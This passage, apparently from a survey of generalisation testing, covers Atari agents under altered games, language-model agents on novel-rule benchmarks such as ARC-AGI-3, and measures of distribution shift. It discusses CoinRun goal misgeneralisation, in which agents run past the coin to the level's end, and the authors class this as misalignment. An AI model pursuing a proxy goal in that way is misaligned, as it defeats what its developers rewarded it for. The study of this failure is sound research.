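If agents fail because they rely on irrelevant parts of the picture, removing those parts should help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) used software to find the objects on the screen and blank out everything else. Some agents received the objects as they looked in the game. Others received plain white boxes, boxes shaded by object type, or a separate image for each type. For comparison, one group learned from the ordinary greyscale screen and another from a list of object positions and other properties.

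| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale screen | 21.0 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects as they look in the game | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate image for each type | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All six groups played ordinary Pong perfectly, so their scores didn't predict how they would differ on the two altered versions. The agents with the list did worst on both, even though they had the ball's exact position. Having accurate information about the ball therefore did not ensure that an agent used it.

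Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the masked pictures helped because a convolutional network combines information from nearby parts of an image. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. In a list, neither the ball nor the opponent's paddle is nearer to the agent's paddle. This explanation is plausible, but the agents that received the ordinary screen also had convolutional networks and still lost to the freezing opponent, so blanking out the background must have helped too.

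Across several games, the masked agents handled changed colours well, but most struggled when the behaviour of objects changed. In Freeway, for example, their scores fell sharply when the cars moved differently. Masking can also make agents less robust, as in River Raid, where the player flies a plane along a winding river. When the river was straightened, the scores of agents that saw the full screen fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while those of agents that received only the objects fell from 7,939 to 2,904. The mask hides the river banks, so these agents may have learned the river's usual course from the objects along it. Some of the drop may instead come from HackAtari leaving objects where they would be on the winding river, which can make some of them impossible to reach.

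The 2025 human study also included agents with object masks, but they trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the pixel-based agents. Farebrother and colleagues found that Freeway agents can get worse at altered versions of the game as they train longer on the original. If the agents with masks do better on altered games, this could be partly because they trained less.

Derstroff and colleagues kept the list of objects but gave their agents each object's position relative to the player. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player then has the same description wherever the two are on the screen. The table shows the average loss of performance without further training.

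| What the agent receives | Game moved within the picture | HackAtari versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 44% | 62% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Positions relative to player, simple network | 5% | 7% |
| Positions relative to player, transformer | About 1% | 4% |

Agents that worked from lists lost much less when they used relative positions. The method almost guarantees the result in the first column, since moving everything by the same amount leaves relative positions unchanged. The 4% loss in the second column is more interesting, but the pixel-based agents lost only 7% on the same versions, so the result doesn't show that relative positions let agents handle the changes that made ordinary agents fail badly.

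The designers also had to tell the system which object mattered. In a separate chasing game, agents made 22.4 catches when positions were measured relative to the player, 1.4 relative to a fixed landmark and 0.7 relative to an irrelevant moving object. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a person's knowledge of the game. The agents also got perfect object positions from the game's memory, which would not be available in most real tasks.

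### Running past the coin

In all these tests, a large drop in score looks like a loss of skill. The best-known case in which the skill clearly survives is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin in its normal place, then moved it to random places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles competently, but often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

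Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and requires no claim about what the network represents inside. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always went together, so the agent got the same reward whichever it pursued. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agents miss it less often.

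CoinRun agents had trained on many levels with different layouts and graphics, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues cite this as a reason why varied levels may not be enough to prevent such errors. Someone has to identify the particular pattern an agent might rely on and include levels where it doesn't hold.

The Pong shortcut is similar, but it concerns how the agent earns points rather than which outcome it pursues. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle may still behave as if it were trying to return the ball, using a poor method of predicting where the ball will be. Delfosse and colleagues group both cases under misalignment, although the remedies could differ. The Pong agent needs a better way to predict the ball's position, while the CoinRun agent can already reach the coin and needs training in which only the coin brings a reward.

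### What behaviour reveals

A score can't separate these cases. Suppose two agents each play 100 CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place, and only the coin earns a point. The numbers are invented:

| | Agent that has lost its skill | Agent that heads for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coins collected | 30 | 30 |
| Levels in which it hit an obstacle and failed | 70 | 0 |
| Levels in which it ran past a coin it could have reached | 0 | 70 |

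Both agents score 30, so a benchmark that reports only the score would rate them equally, even though the second collects a coin only when one is in its way. Recording how far each agent gets and what it does near the coin is enough to distinguish them. The same check would help with Kangaroo. An agent that waits on the ground floor, punching at nothing, has kept a habit that used to earn points, while one that tries to climb and keeps falling lacks a skill.

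Maps of the pixels that influence a network's decision are less useful. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as we would expect from an agent that plays properly. They show that the opponent's paddle matters to the decision, but not how the agent uses it. Delfosse and colleagues therefore argue that altered games are necessary to find such errors.

Researchers could test the Pong explanation more directly by changing where the screen shows the opponent's paddle while leaving the game itself unchanged. They would replay the same approaching ball many times, drawing the opponent's paddle slightly higher or lower each time, but always somewhere it could normally be. If the agent's own paddle moves up and down to match, the agent is using the opponent's position to decide where to move. If the agent makes the same move every time, it isn't using that position, and its failure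 against the freezing opponent must have another cause, such as balls arriving at unfamiliar angles because the opponent hits them from unusual places. Erratic moves that don't follow the drawn paddle would suggest that the altered image disrupts the agent's play.

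## What do games with new or changed rules measure in language-model agents?

Games with new or changed rules can measure whether a language-model agent follows instructions that conflict with its training data, or whether it can work out rules it hasn't been given. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The DQN agents in the Atari tests had trained on only one game, so any change to that game was new to them. A language model's training data usually includes rulebooks, strategy guides and forum posts about most well-known games, so an "altered" game for a language-model agent is one that differs from what people have written about the game.

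Some researchers state the changed rules in the prompt. Others hide the rules, so the agent has to discover them by playing. Others build games that are meant to be entirely new. A low score can have a different cause in each case.

### Rules stated in the prompt

In an early test, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?*) asked language models whether short sequences of opening moves were legal, first in ordinary chess and then with the knights' and bishops' starting squares swapped. They also asked where those pieces started, to check that the models had understood the change. GPT-4 mostly passed this check, but it judged the moves much less accurately than in ordinary chess. This suggests that it relied partly on openings from its training data instead of applying the rules to the new position.

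The swapped arrangement is one of the 960 starting positions in Chess960, a variant that people have played since the 1990s, so although it was rare in GPT-4's training data, it was probably not absent. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on arcade-style games with the rules written out. Its 118 games are written in a language that describes a game's objects and rules in a few lines of text. Software turns each rule into a sentence, for example that the player picks up a key by touching it. At every step, the model receives these sentences, a map of letters and symbols, and its position. In the standard setting, it chooses each move without any record of earlier ones.

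GPT-4o-mini, a small model, won about 10% of its episodes across all 118 games. The researchers then ran nine models on six of the games, with 25 episodes per game. The table gives win rates for three of those models and for olets, a program that plans by trying out moves in a simulation of the game.

| Game | Gemini 3 Flash | o3-mini | DeepSeek-r3.2 | olets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80% | 80% | 28% | 100% |
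| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Escape | 96% | 44% | 60% | 68% |
| Zelda | 76% | 72% | 64% | 76% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 68% | 52% | 56% | 24% |
| Sokoban, levels by human designers | 4% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of the generated levels but only 4% of the human-designed ones, although it received the same rules for both. Its failures on the human-designed levels are therefore more likely due to poor planning than to misunderstanding the rules. Models also had trouble finding their way. In lost episodes, they walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row, compared with 14 in the episodes they won.

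We can't learn from these results how a change of rules affects a model, because each game has only one set of rules. Many of the games also imitate existing arcade games that a model may have read about. The chess experiment was better designed to measure the effect of a rule change, because it compared ordinary and altered versions of the same task.

### Rules that the agent has to discover

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. In another, Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and rejects. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, then plays each game five times, except for five harder games, which it plays ten times.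 Its parameters stay fixed, but it may carry information from one attempt to the next.

The score from a first attempt would mean little in such a game, because no agent can know in advance that the game rewards stealing lunches. An agent that knows a lot about real offices will probably start by working hard, and its low score would reflect how odd the rule is. If the score rises over later episodes, the agent has probably learned from the feedback.

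Li, Qiu and colleagues express each score as a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible. They measure improvement as

learning gain = (average of the last k scores) − (average of the first k scores)

where k is 2 for games with five episodes and 3 for games with ten. As a control, they tested agents that forget everything between episodes. The table compares these with agents that receive the full record of earlier episodes.

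| Model | Carried over | Average score | Best score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Nothing | 31.9 | 54.7 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Full record | 48.0 | 63.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 36.6 | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full record | 48.2 | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Nothing | 30.5 | 48.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Full record | 37.3 | 48.7 | +5.9 |

Agents without memory did not improve, so the other agents' gains must come from what they carried over between episodes. The −5.1 for Opus 5 is a reason to be cautious about small differences, since an agent that starts afresh each time has no reason to get worse. The drop may be chance, or some of the later episodes may have been harder. GPT-5 Mini's best score was the same with and without memory. The best score is a poor measure of learning, because an agent that plays erratically can get one good result in five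 or ten attempts even if it forgets how it did so.

Several other methods replace the full record with a summary or a list of lessons, which can turn a single failure into too broad a rule. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems, one Opus 5 agent tried to combine jade with opal and failed. The method then rewrote the agent's instructions to rule out all combinations of that level, including ones the agent had never tried. Keeping the full record worked better than any of the summarising methods with Kimi K3, but two of those methods had slightly higher average scores than the full record with Opus 5.

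A low score also doesn't prove that an agent failed to find the rule. In Haunted Inn, players give rooms to guests with various taboos. One Opus 5 agent stated the relevant taboos correctly but assigned rooms without looking ahead, and had no safe room left for a later guest.

Pairs of games that differ in one hidden rule would be still more informative. Researchers could write an office game in which hard work leads to promotion, and an otherwise identical one in which stealing lunches leads to promotion. An agent that relies on what it has read would start well in the first game and poorly in the second. The number of episodes it needed to catch up would show how readily it gives up an expectation when the evidence contradicts it.

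### Repeating a move or learning a rule

In ten of the 20 games, the same situation returns in every episode, so an agent can improve by repeating moves that worked. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change while the rule stays the same. In Poisoner, where the menu changes, GPT-5 Mini repeatedly served the top dish even though the king had rejected dishes from that position. Opus 5 inferred which properties the king liked and looked for them on each new menu.

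To measure this difference, Li, Qiu and colleagues also ran the changing games with the situation held fixed. They fitted a straight line to each agent's scores over ten episodes and compared the slopes, in points per episode. OpenCode and Codex are harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its history and carries out its actions.

| Agent | Same situation | New situation each time |
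|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope of these agents when the situation repeated, but its slope was less than half as steep when the situation changed. Much of what it learned was apparently specific to particular people or objects.

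However, a slope can understate fast learning. An agent that scores 20 in the first episode and 100 in the other nine has a slope of 4.4, while one that climbs steadily from 20 to 65 has a slope of 5, although the first learned far more and did so after one attempt. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower slope in Codex than in OpenCode when the situation repeats, even though its scores across the 20 games are much higher in Codex. The average score for each episode would show the difference better than a fitted line.

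### Comparison with people

Li, Qiu and colleagues also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. They report that the top human players had a higher best score than any agent, 84.3 compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code, its own company's harness. But the human figure is based on the best person in each game separately, while the agent's figure is an average of three runs. The average best score over all participants was 43.6, lower than that of every agent they tested except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

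That doesn't establish that agents learn better than people, either. Some agents could write and run programs, which the students weren't allowed to do. The students were paid to take part, with a bonus for the highest scores, and some clearly stopped experimenting. In a game about predicting an unknown machine's output, the two best players ran 40 and 17 tests in their first episode and none in their last.

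The researchers suggest that people explore more than agents do. After a drop in score, the top three human players reached a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and agents did so 52 times out of 238 (22%). This difference could be due to chance. The three players were also selected for their high best scores, which favours people who recovered from setbacks.

### New versions of popular games

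*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for producing games to test AI systems, with ideas taken from the Apple App Store and the game shop Steam. The researchers had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games. Human players then reported faults and the model corrected them, which took about half an hour per game. The researchers published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

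The study tested 106 people and seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each person played ten games for two minutes each. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. The model also received a description of the game, recent screenshots, and a scratchpad for notes.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median overall. Ying and colleagues set the human median to 100 in each game, raised any model score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean over all games. This average gives great weight to failures, so 8.5% is not the model's typical level of play. A model that scored 1 or less in 35 games and 27 in the other 65 would score 8.5 overall. One that matched the human median in 60 games and scored 1 or less in the other 40 would score only 16. The actual results had a similar split, with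 almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and usually 10% to 30% of the human score in the rest.

Slow reactions don't seem to explain most of the gap, because the models did about as badly on games that need little timing or coordination. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores may no longer describe the best systems.

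The games also closely copy popular ones, even though their code is new. Every source game had at least 10,000 reviews, and people rated the mechanics of the copies as very similar to the originals, at 86 out of 100. A model's training data may well include text about the original game, just as an image model's may include other people's sketches. The platform lets people add new mechanics to the copies, and these variants would test adaptation better than the copies alone.

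### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by leaving out both the rules and the goal. In its abstract, turn-based puzzle games, the player has to try actions, find out what they do, and work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, designed the games to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as what an object is.

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Claims from the spring that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games without instructions are therefore out of date, at least for games of this kind.

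ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so someone who takes more actions to finish can lose points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

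The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a harder standard than the typical participant because it excludes people who gave up. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, and Astra's results contradict this. However, these results come from the harness in which Astra scored almost 100%, not the Standard one.

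### The model or the harness?

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets it use its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between actions and compress long histories (compaction). Neither harness explains the rules of the games.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does before acting:

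| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning and its own memory features than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. ARC Prize does not separate the effects of the two memory features. If the lowest reasoning setting really switches reasoning off, there would be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% would have to come mainly from how the second harness handles the history.

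OpenAI found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra agree with its explanation.

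The low scores of earlier models therefore reflected more than an inability to learn new games. A language model's Standard score also depends on how well it writes notes for later steps, when it no longer has the reasoning behind them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the environments isolate abstract reasoning, which may be true for people, since they remember their last move without any special arrangement.

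The Standard harness is still defensible. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that fair comparisons need a standardised approach without company-specific settings. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. But the same interface can disadvantage some models more than others, because a model trained with its reasoning preserved loses more when the harness deletes it.

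The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can learn these games when it works as its developer intended. For comparing models from different companies, the Standard score is better, as long as readers remember what it includes. Mixing the two scores exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness for both, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

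*Learn2Play Bench* reports a similar gap between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This 17-point gap is larger than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 in the same harness. Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.6 Sol's gap to companies training their models in their own harnesses and adapting the harnesses to the models.

When a harness gives a model more tools, the result depends less on the model alone. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The people in ARC Prize's study could not run code and had no scratchpad. A result with such tools is evidence of what the whole system can do, but it isn't directly comparable with those people's results.

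### The case for games nobody has played

Julian Togelius, a games researcher and co-author of *GVGAI-LLM*, and his colleagues argue that a benchmark should be able to produce new games indefinitely. If developers adapt their models to the existing games, evaluators can write new rules and levels in the same description language. A fixed collection such as the Atari games offers no protection against this adaptation once people have published everything about the games.

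Ying and colleagues argue more broadly for testing AI systems on samples from all the games that people could invent and enjoy, and for giving people and machines the same amount of play. People design games partly as practice for real activities, so these games together should call on most of the abilities that people need in life. Using only human games also excludes the vast number of possible games that nobody would want to play, on which a failure would mean little.

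Being able to generate endless games does not guarantee that they will be novel. All the games in one description language share the same kinds of objects, moves and collisions, and a developer can generate practice games as easily as an evaluator can generate tests. If a model had trained on thousands of these games, a new one would have new rules but still come from the training distribution, much like a new level from a familiar generator for a Procgen agent. Keeping the test games private prevents developers from copying them, but developers can still train models on similar games.

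ARC-AGI-3 may face the same problem. It has 25 public games, and developers can build others like them, so outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. Practice on the public games may carry over imperfectly to the other games used for the official score. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one successful entrant in its competition did not find results on the public games a reliable guide to that score.

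The claim that success across games would demonstrate general intelligence is harder to defend. Games have fixed rules, clear endings and quick feedback, which many real tasks lack. ARC Prize says that Astra's near-perfect result on its games does not prove general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Ying and colleagues could reply that their proposal covers a far wider range of games, including social ones. But their first 100 are mostly casual games that people can learn in minutes, so they don't yet test whether a wider range answers the objection.

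People and agents given equal time on a new game still do not have equal experience, because people bring knowledge from elsewhere, as they did in the Atari comparison. The difference is smaller for language-model agents, which bring a great deal of written knowledge and can learn during play, but their knowledge still comes from different sources than people's.

A completely new game has no ordinary version to compare it with. GPT-4 did worse at chess with swapped pieces, but its result on ordinary chess showed that it could handle the task in a familiar form. A model that fails at a new puzzle game may have misread the picture, forgotten its last move, missed the rule or planned badly, and the score is the same in each case. A new game makes it less likely that the model is repeating something it has read, but researchers need other controls, such as agents without memory or a version with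 the rules written out, to find out why the model failed.

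## Can the size of a distribution shift be measured?

Researchers can measure how far apart two sets of inputs are, but the result depends on which features they compare, and no measure so far reliably predicts how much accuracy a model will lose. The word "sketch" doesn't specify the size of the change, so we can't say whether sketches are a bigger shift than paintings. We also can't find the point at which a classifier starts to fail, because a standard sketch test has no pictures partway between a photograph and a drawing.

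### A limit on test error

The classical result that connects distance with error is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates. It covers tasks with two possible labels, such as "dog" and "not dog", and assumes that training picks a classifier h from a fixed family, for example all networks of one design. For a classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches, it reads

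sketch error of h ≤ photo error of h + d + λ

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the photographs and some share of the sketches. The divergence d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of photo error and sketch error that any single classifier in the family can reach. If one of them could label both kinds of picture perfectly, λ would be 0.

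To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. When h mislabels a sketch, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree, so the sketch error of h is at most the sketch error of h* plus their disagreement on sketches. That disagreement is at most d larger than their disagreement on photographs. When they disagree about a photograph, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their photo errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

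Suppose h gets 5% of photographs wrong, d is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. The bound then guarantees only that the sketch error is at most 65%. This is no help, because random guessing between two labels gives an error of 50%.

With neural networks, d can easily be close to its maximum of 1. One network might answer "dog" to everything, while another answers "dog" to photographs and "not dog" to black lines on white paper. They agree on every photograph and disagree on nearly every sketch. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the bound's looseness to taking the worst case over both classifiers, even though one of them, the trained network, is already known. A later version of the bound is tighter because it holds the trained network fixed and varies only the other classifier. However, a flexible family still contains a network that matches the trained one on photographs and disagrees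 with it on sketches.

A simpler family of classifiers usually has a smaller d, but λ may then grow, because a simple classifier may not be accurate on both kinds of picture. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) compares a linear and a nonlinear family and finds very different divergences for the same pair of datasets. The bound therefore gives no single distance between photographs and sketches. Calculating λ also requires labelled sketches, and anyone who has those can measure the error on them directly.

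The bound has been more useful for designing training methods. According to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), methods that make a network's features similar across domains are designed to reduce the first two terms, the training error and the divergence, but can still leave λ large. A network that turned every picture into the same list of numbers would have a divergence of 0, but it couldn't distinguish a dog from a chair.

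Another approach is to look for warning signs in the trained model instead of measuring the shift. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested many such signs on small image networks. One was sharpness, which is how much the training error rises when the network's parameters change slightly. Signs that predicted the drop in accuracy from training images to ordinary test images did not reliably predict the drop to corrupted ones. Sharpness was among the better signs for choosing a model with a small drop, though such a model may still be inaccurate.

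### Telling two sets apart

*Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning* (2019) notes that even Ben-David and colleagues used a simpler divergence in their experiments, because d is hard to estimate. A common substitute is to train a classifier to predict which set each picture came from. If the sets are equally large, an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that the sets don't overlap. If half of each set consisted of pictures equally common in both, and the other half of pictures found only in that set, the best possible accuracy would be 75%.

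A classifier trained to tell photographs from sketches would score close to 100%, since colour alone separates most of ImageNet-Sketch from ordinary photographs. But colour also separates photographs from their greyscale copies, and in Burgert and colleagues' test a basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale copies. A classifier can therefore separate two sets using a difference that may have little to do with the task.

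### Distance to the nearest training picture

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this ceiling. Friedman and Chowers define it as the average distance from each test picture x to the closest training picture y:

distance = (1/M) × Σₓ min over y of d(x, y)

M is the number of test pictures and d(x, y) is any measure of distance between two pictures. In the following invented example, each picture has a texture score and a shape score, and d is the straight-line distance. The training set is two photographs with scores of (8, 2) and (9, 6).

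| Test picture | Texture, shape | Distance using both | Distance using shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch 1 | 2, 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Sketch 2 | 1, 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Photograph from an odd angle | 8, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Photograph from another odd angle | 9, 10 | 4 | 4 |

The sketches are on average 7 units from the training set and the odd photographs 3 units, so the sketches seem to be the larger shift. If only shape counts, the sketches are at distance 0 and the odd photographs are still at 3. The pictures are the same in both columns, so someone has to decide which way of measuring distance fits the task.

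The same choice arises with the other measures that Ilievski and colleagues list, such as the angle between two pictures' feature vectors or the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions of features. For language models, perplexity is a common proxy for shift, and it is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

Raw pixels are a poor choice of features for measuring a shift, because mirroring a photograph of a dog changes most of its pixels but not its label. A shift that barely changes the task can also be large for the trained system, as when Derstroff and colleagues' pixel-based agents failed after an Atari game moved slightly within the picture. Using the tested network's own features might capture this sensitivity, but then which of two tests has the larger shift could depend on the network.

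### Separate numbers for inputs and labels

NICO++ is unusual in measuring covariate shift (a change in the inputs) separately from concept shift (a change in their correct labels). To estimate covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks to disagree as much as possible on one set of domains and as little as possible on another. Their estimate is the difference between the two disagreement rates. For concept shift, they trained one network on each set and measured how often the two disagreed on each set. They report both rates.

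| | PACS | DomainNet | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.325 | 0.302 | 0.338 |
| Concept shift, lower value | 0.434 | 0.247 | 0.152 |
| Concept shift, higher value | 0.537 | 0.612 | 0.192 |

NICO++ varies the background rather than the style, yet its covariate shift is nearly the same size as that of PACS and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing the background can shift the data as much as changing the style.

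The concept-shift figures are harder to accept. People label a drawn dog and a photographed dog the same way, so the true concept shift in PACS should be close to 0, not around 0.5. The estimate is high because it uses trained networks in place of the true labels. If a network trained on photographs mislabels sketches, its labels differ from those of the network trained on sketches, and the method counts the difference as a change in what the labels mean. The measure therefore includes much of the generalisation failure it is supposed to help explain.

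Zhang and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on test error from these quantities. With the PACS estimates, the bounds are 21% and 76% for a model with no training error. Ordinary training in DomainBed averaged about 14% error on PACS, below the lower bound. DomainBed used different training and a different split of the domains, but the mismatch is another reason to doubt that the estimates measure the true shift.

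### New inputs or a misleading cue

Two shifts of the same size can call for different remedies. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish diversity shift, where the test contains features that never occurred in training, from correlation shift, where familiar features no longer go with the same labels. Both concern features that don't determine the label, such as the colour of a digit. For a feature z with a limited number of values, their measures are

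diversity shift = ½ × Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values that occur in only one set

correlation shift = ½ × Σ √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ over labels y of |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values that occur in both

Here p is a value's probability in the training set and q is its probability in the test set. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either set.

Suppose the only such feature is drawing style, with photographs in training and pencil lines in the test. Neither style occurs in both sets, so the diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and the correlation shift is 0. In a second example, digits come in two equally common colours, and colour gives the right label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Both colours occur equally often in both sets, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the square root is 0.5 and the differences in label probability add up to 0.8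 + 0.8 = 1.6, which multiply to give 0.8. The correlation shift is half the sum over the two colours, ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

For real images, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and applied the measures to the features it learned. They found that diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home and Camelyon17 (tissue samples from different hospitals), while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST. They also compared 15 specialised methods with ordinary training, and most beat it on at most one of the two groups of datasets. This may partly explain why DomainBed found so little benefit from specialised methods on average.

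The type of shift is little help in predicting how models will behave. On Camelyon17, models with equal accuracy on the training hospitals differ widely on the new one, and knowing that the dataset is in the same group as PACS doesn't help predict this.

Freezing the Pong opponent is mainly a correlation shift if the feature is the height of the opponent's paddle. Every height occurs in ordinary play, but after the change the height no longer reliably indicates where the agent should move. If the feature is instead the positions of the paddle and the ball together, some combinations may be new, which would make the change partly a diversity shift. The agent's own play also affects which positions occur, so two agents tested on the same altered game can face shifts of different sizes.

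### Shifts of adjustable size

Generated images let researchers change the size of a shift gradually. Friedman and Chowers used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a chosen class. They made training pictures from one region of the possible codes and test pictures from another. They define the shift's intensity as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

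intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap / size of the test region)

In one version, the training region is half of a sphere and the test region is the same half turned by some angle. At 45 degrees, a quarter of the test region lies outside the training region, so the intensity is 0.25, and at 90 degrees it is 0.5. In a second version the region grows, and in a third the codes get longer. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge that the definition ignores how often pictures come from each part of a region.

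The pictures looked much the same to people at every setting, but all the classifiers became less accurate as the shift grew. The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the nearest-neighbour distance, with no clear threshold and a different slope for each model. Random changes to the training pictures made the slope shallower but did not flatten it. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region hardly helped, while training on pictures from all regions eliminated the drop.

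This is the best evidence that a distance can predict a loss of accuracy, but it covers only shifts made with one generator. Nobody has shown that sketches would lie on the same line, and the texture and shape example suggests that they might not.

*CNS-Bench* grades shifts that people can name, including pencil sketch, cartoon and snow. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. For each of 100 classes and 14 shifts, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that moves the output from, say, "goose" towards "goose in pencil sketch style". They add the adapter to the model's own weights after multiplying it by a scale s:

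new weights = original weights + s × adapter

The picture is unchanged when s is 0 and becomes more like a sketch as s increases. The researchers start each series from the same random numbers and leave the adapter off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which keeps the object's outline and position similar. This is much closer to changing one thing at a time than comparing photographs with unrelated drawings from the web.

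The failure point is the smallest scale at which a classifier gets a given picture wrong. Failures built up gradually with snow, but many of those with cartoons occurred around a scale of 1.5, perhaps because classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

Rankings also changed with the size of the shift. The table gives average accuracy over all 14 shifts for a modern convolutional network, an older one and a version of CLIP:

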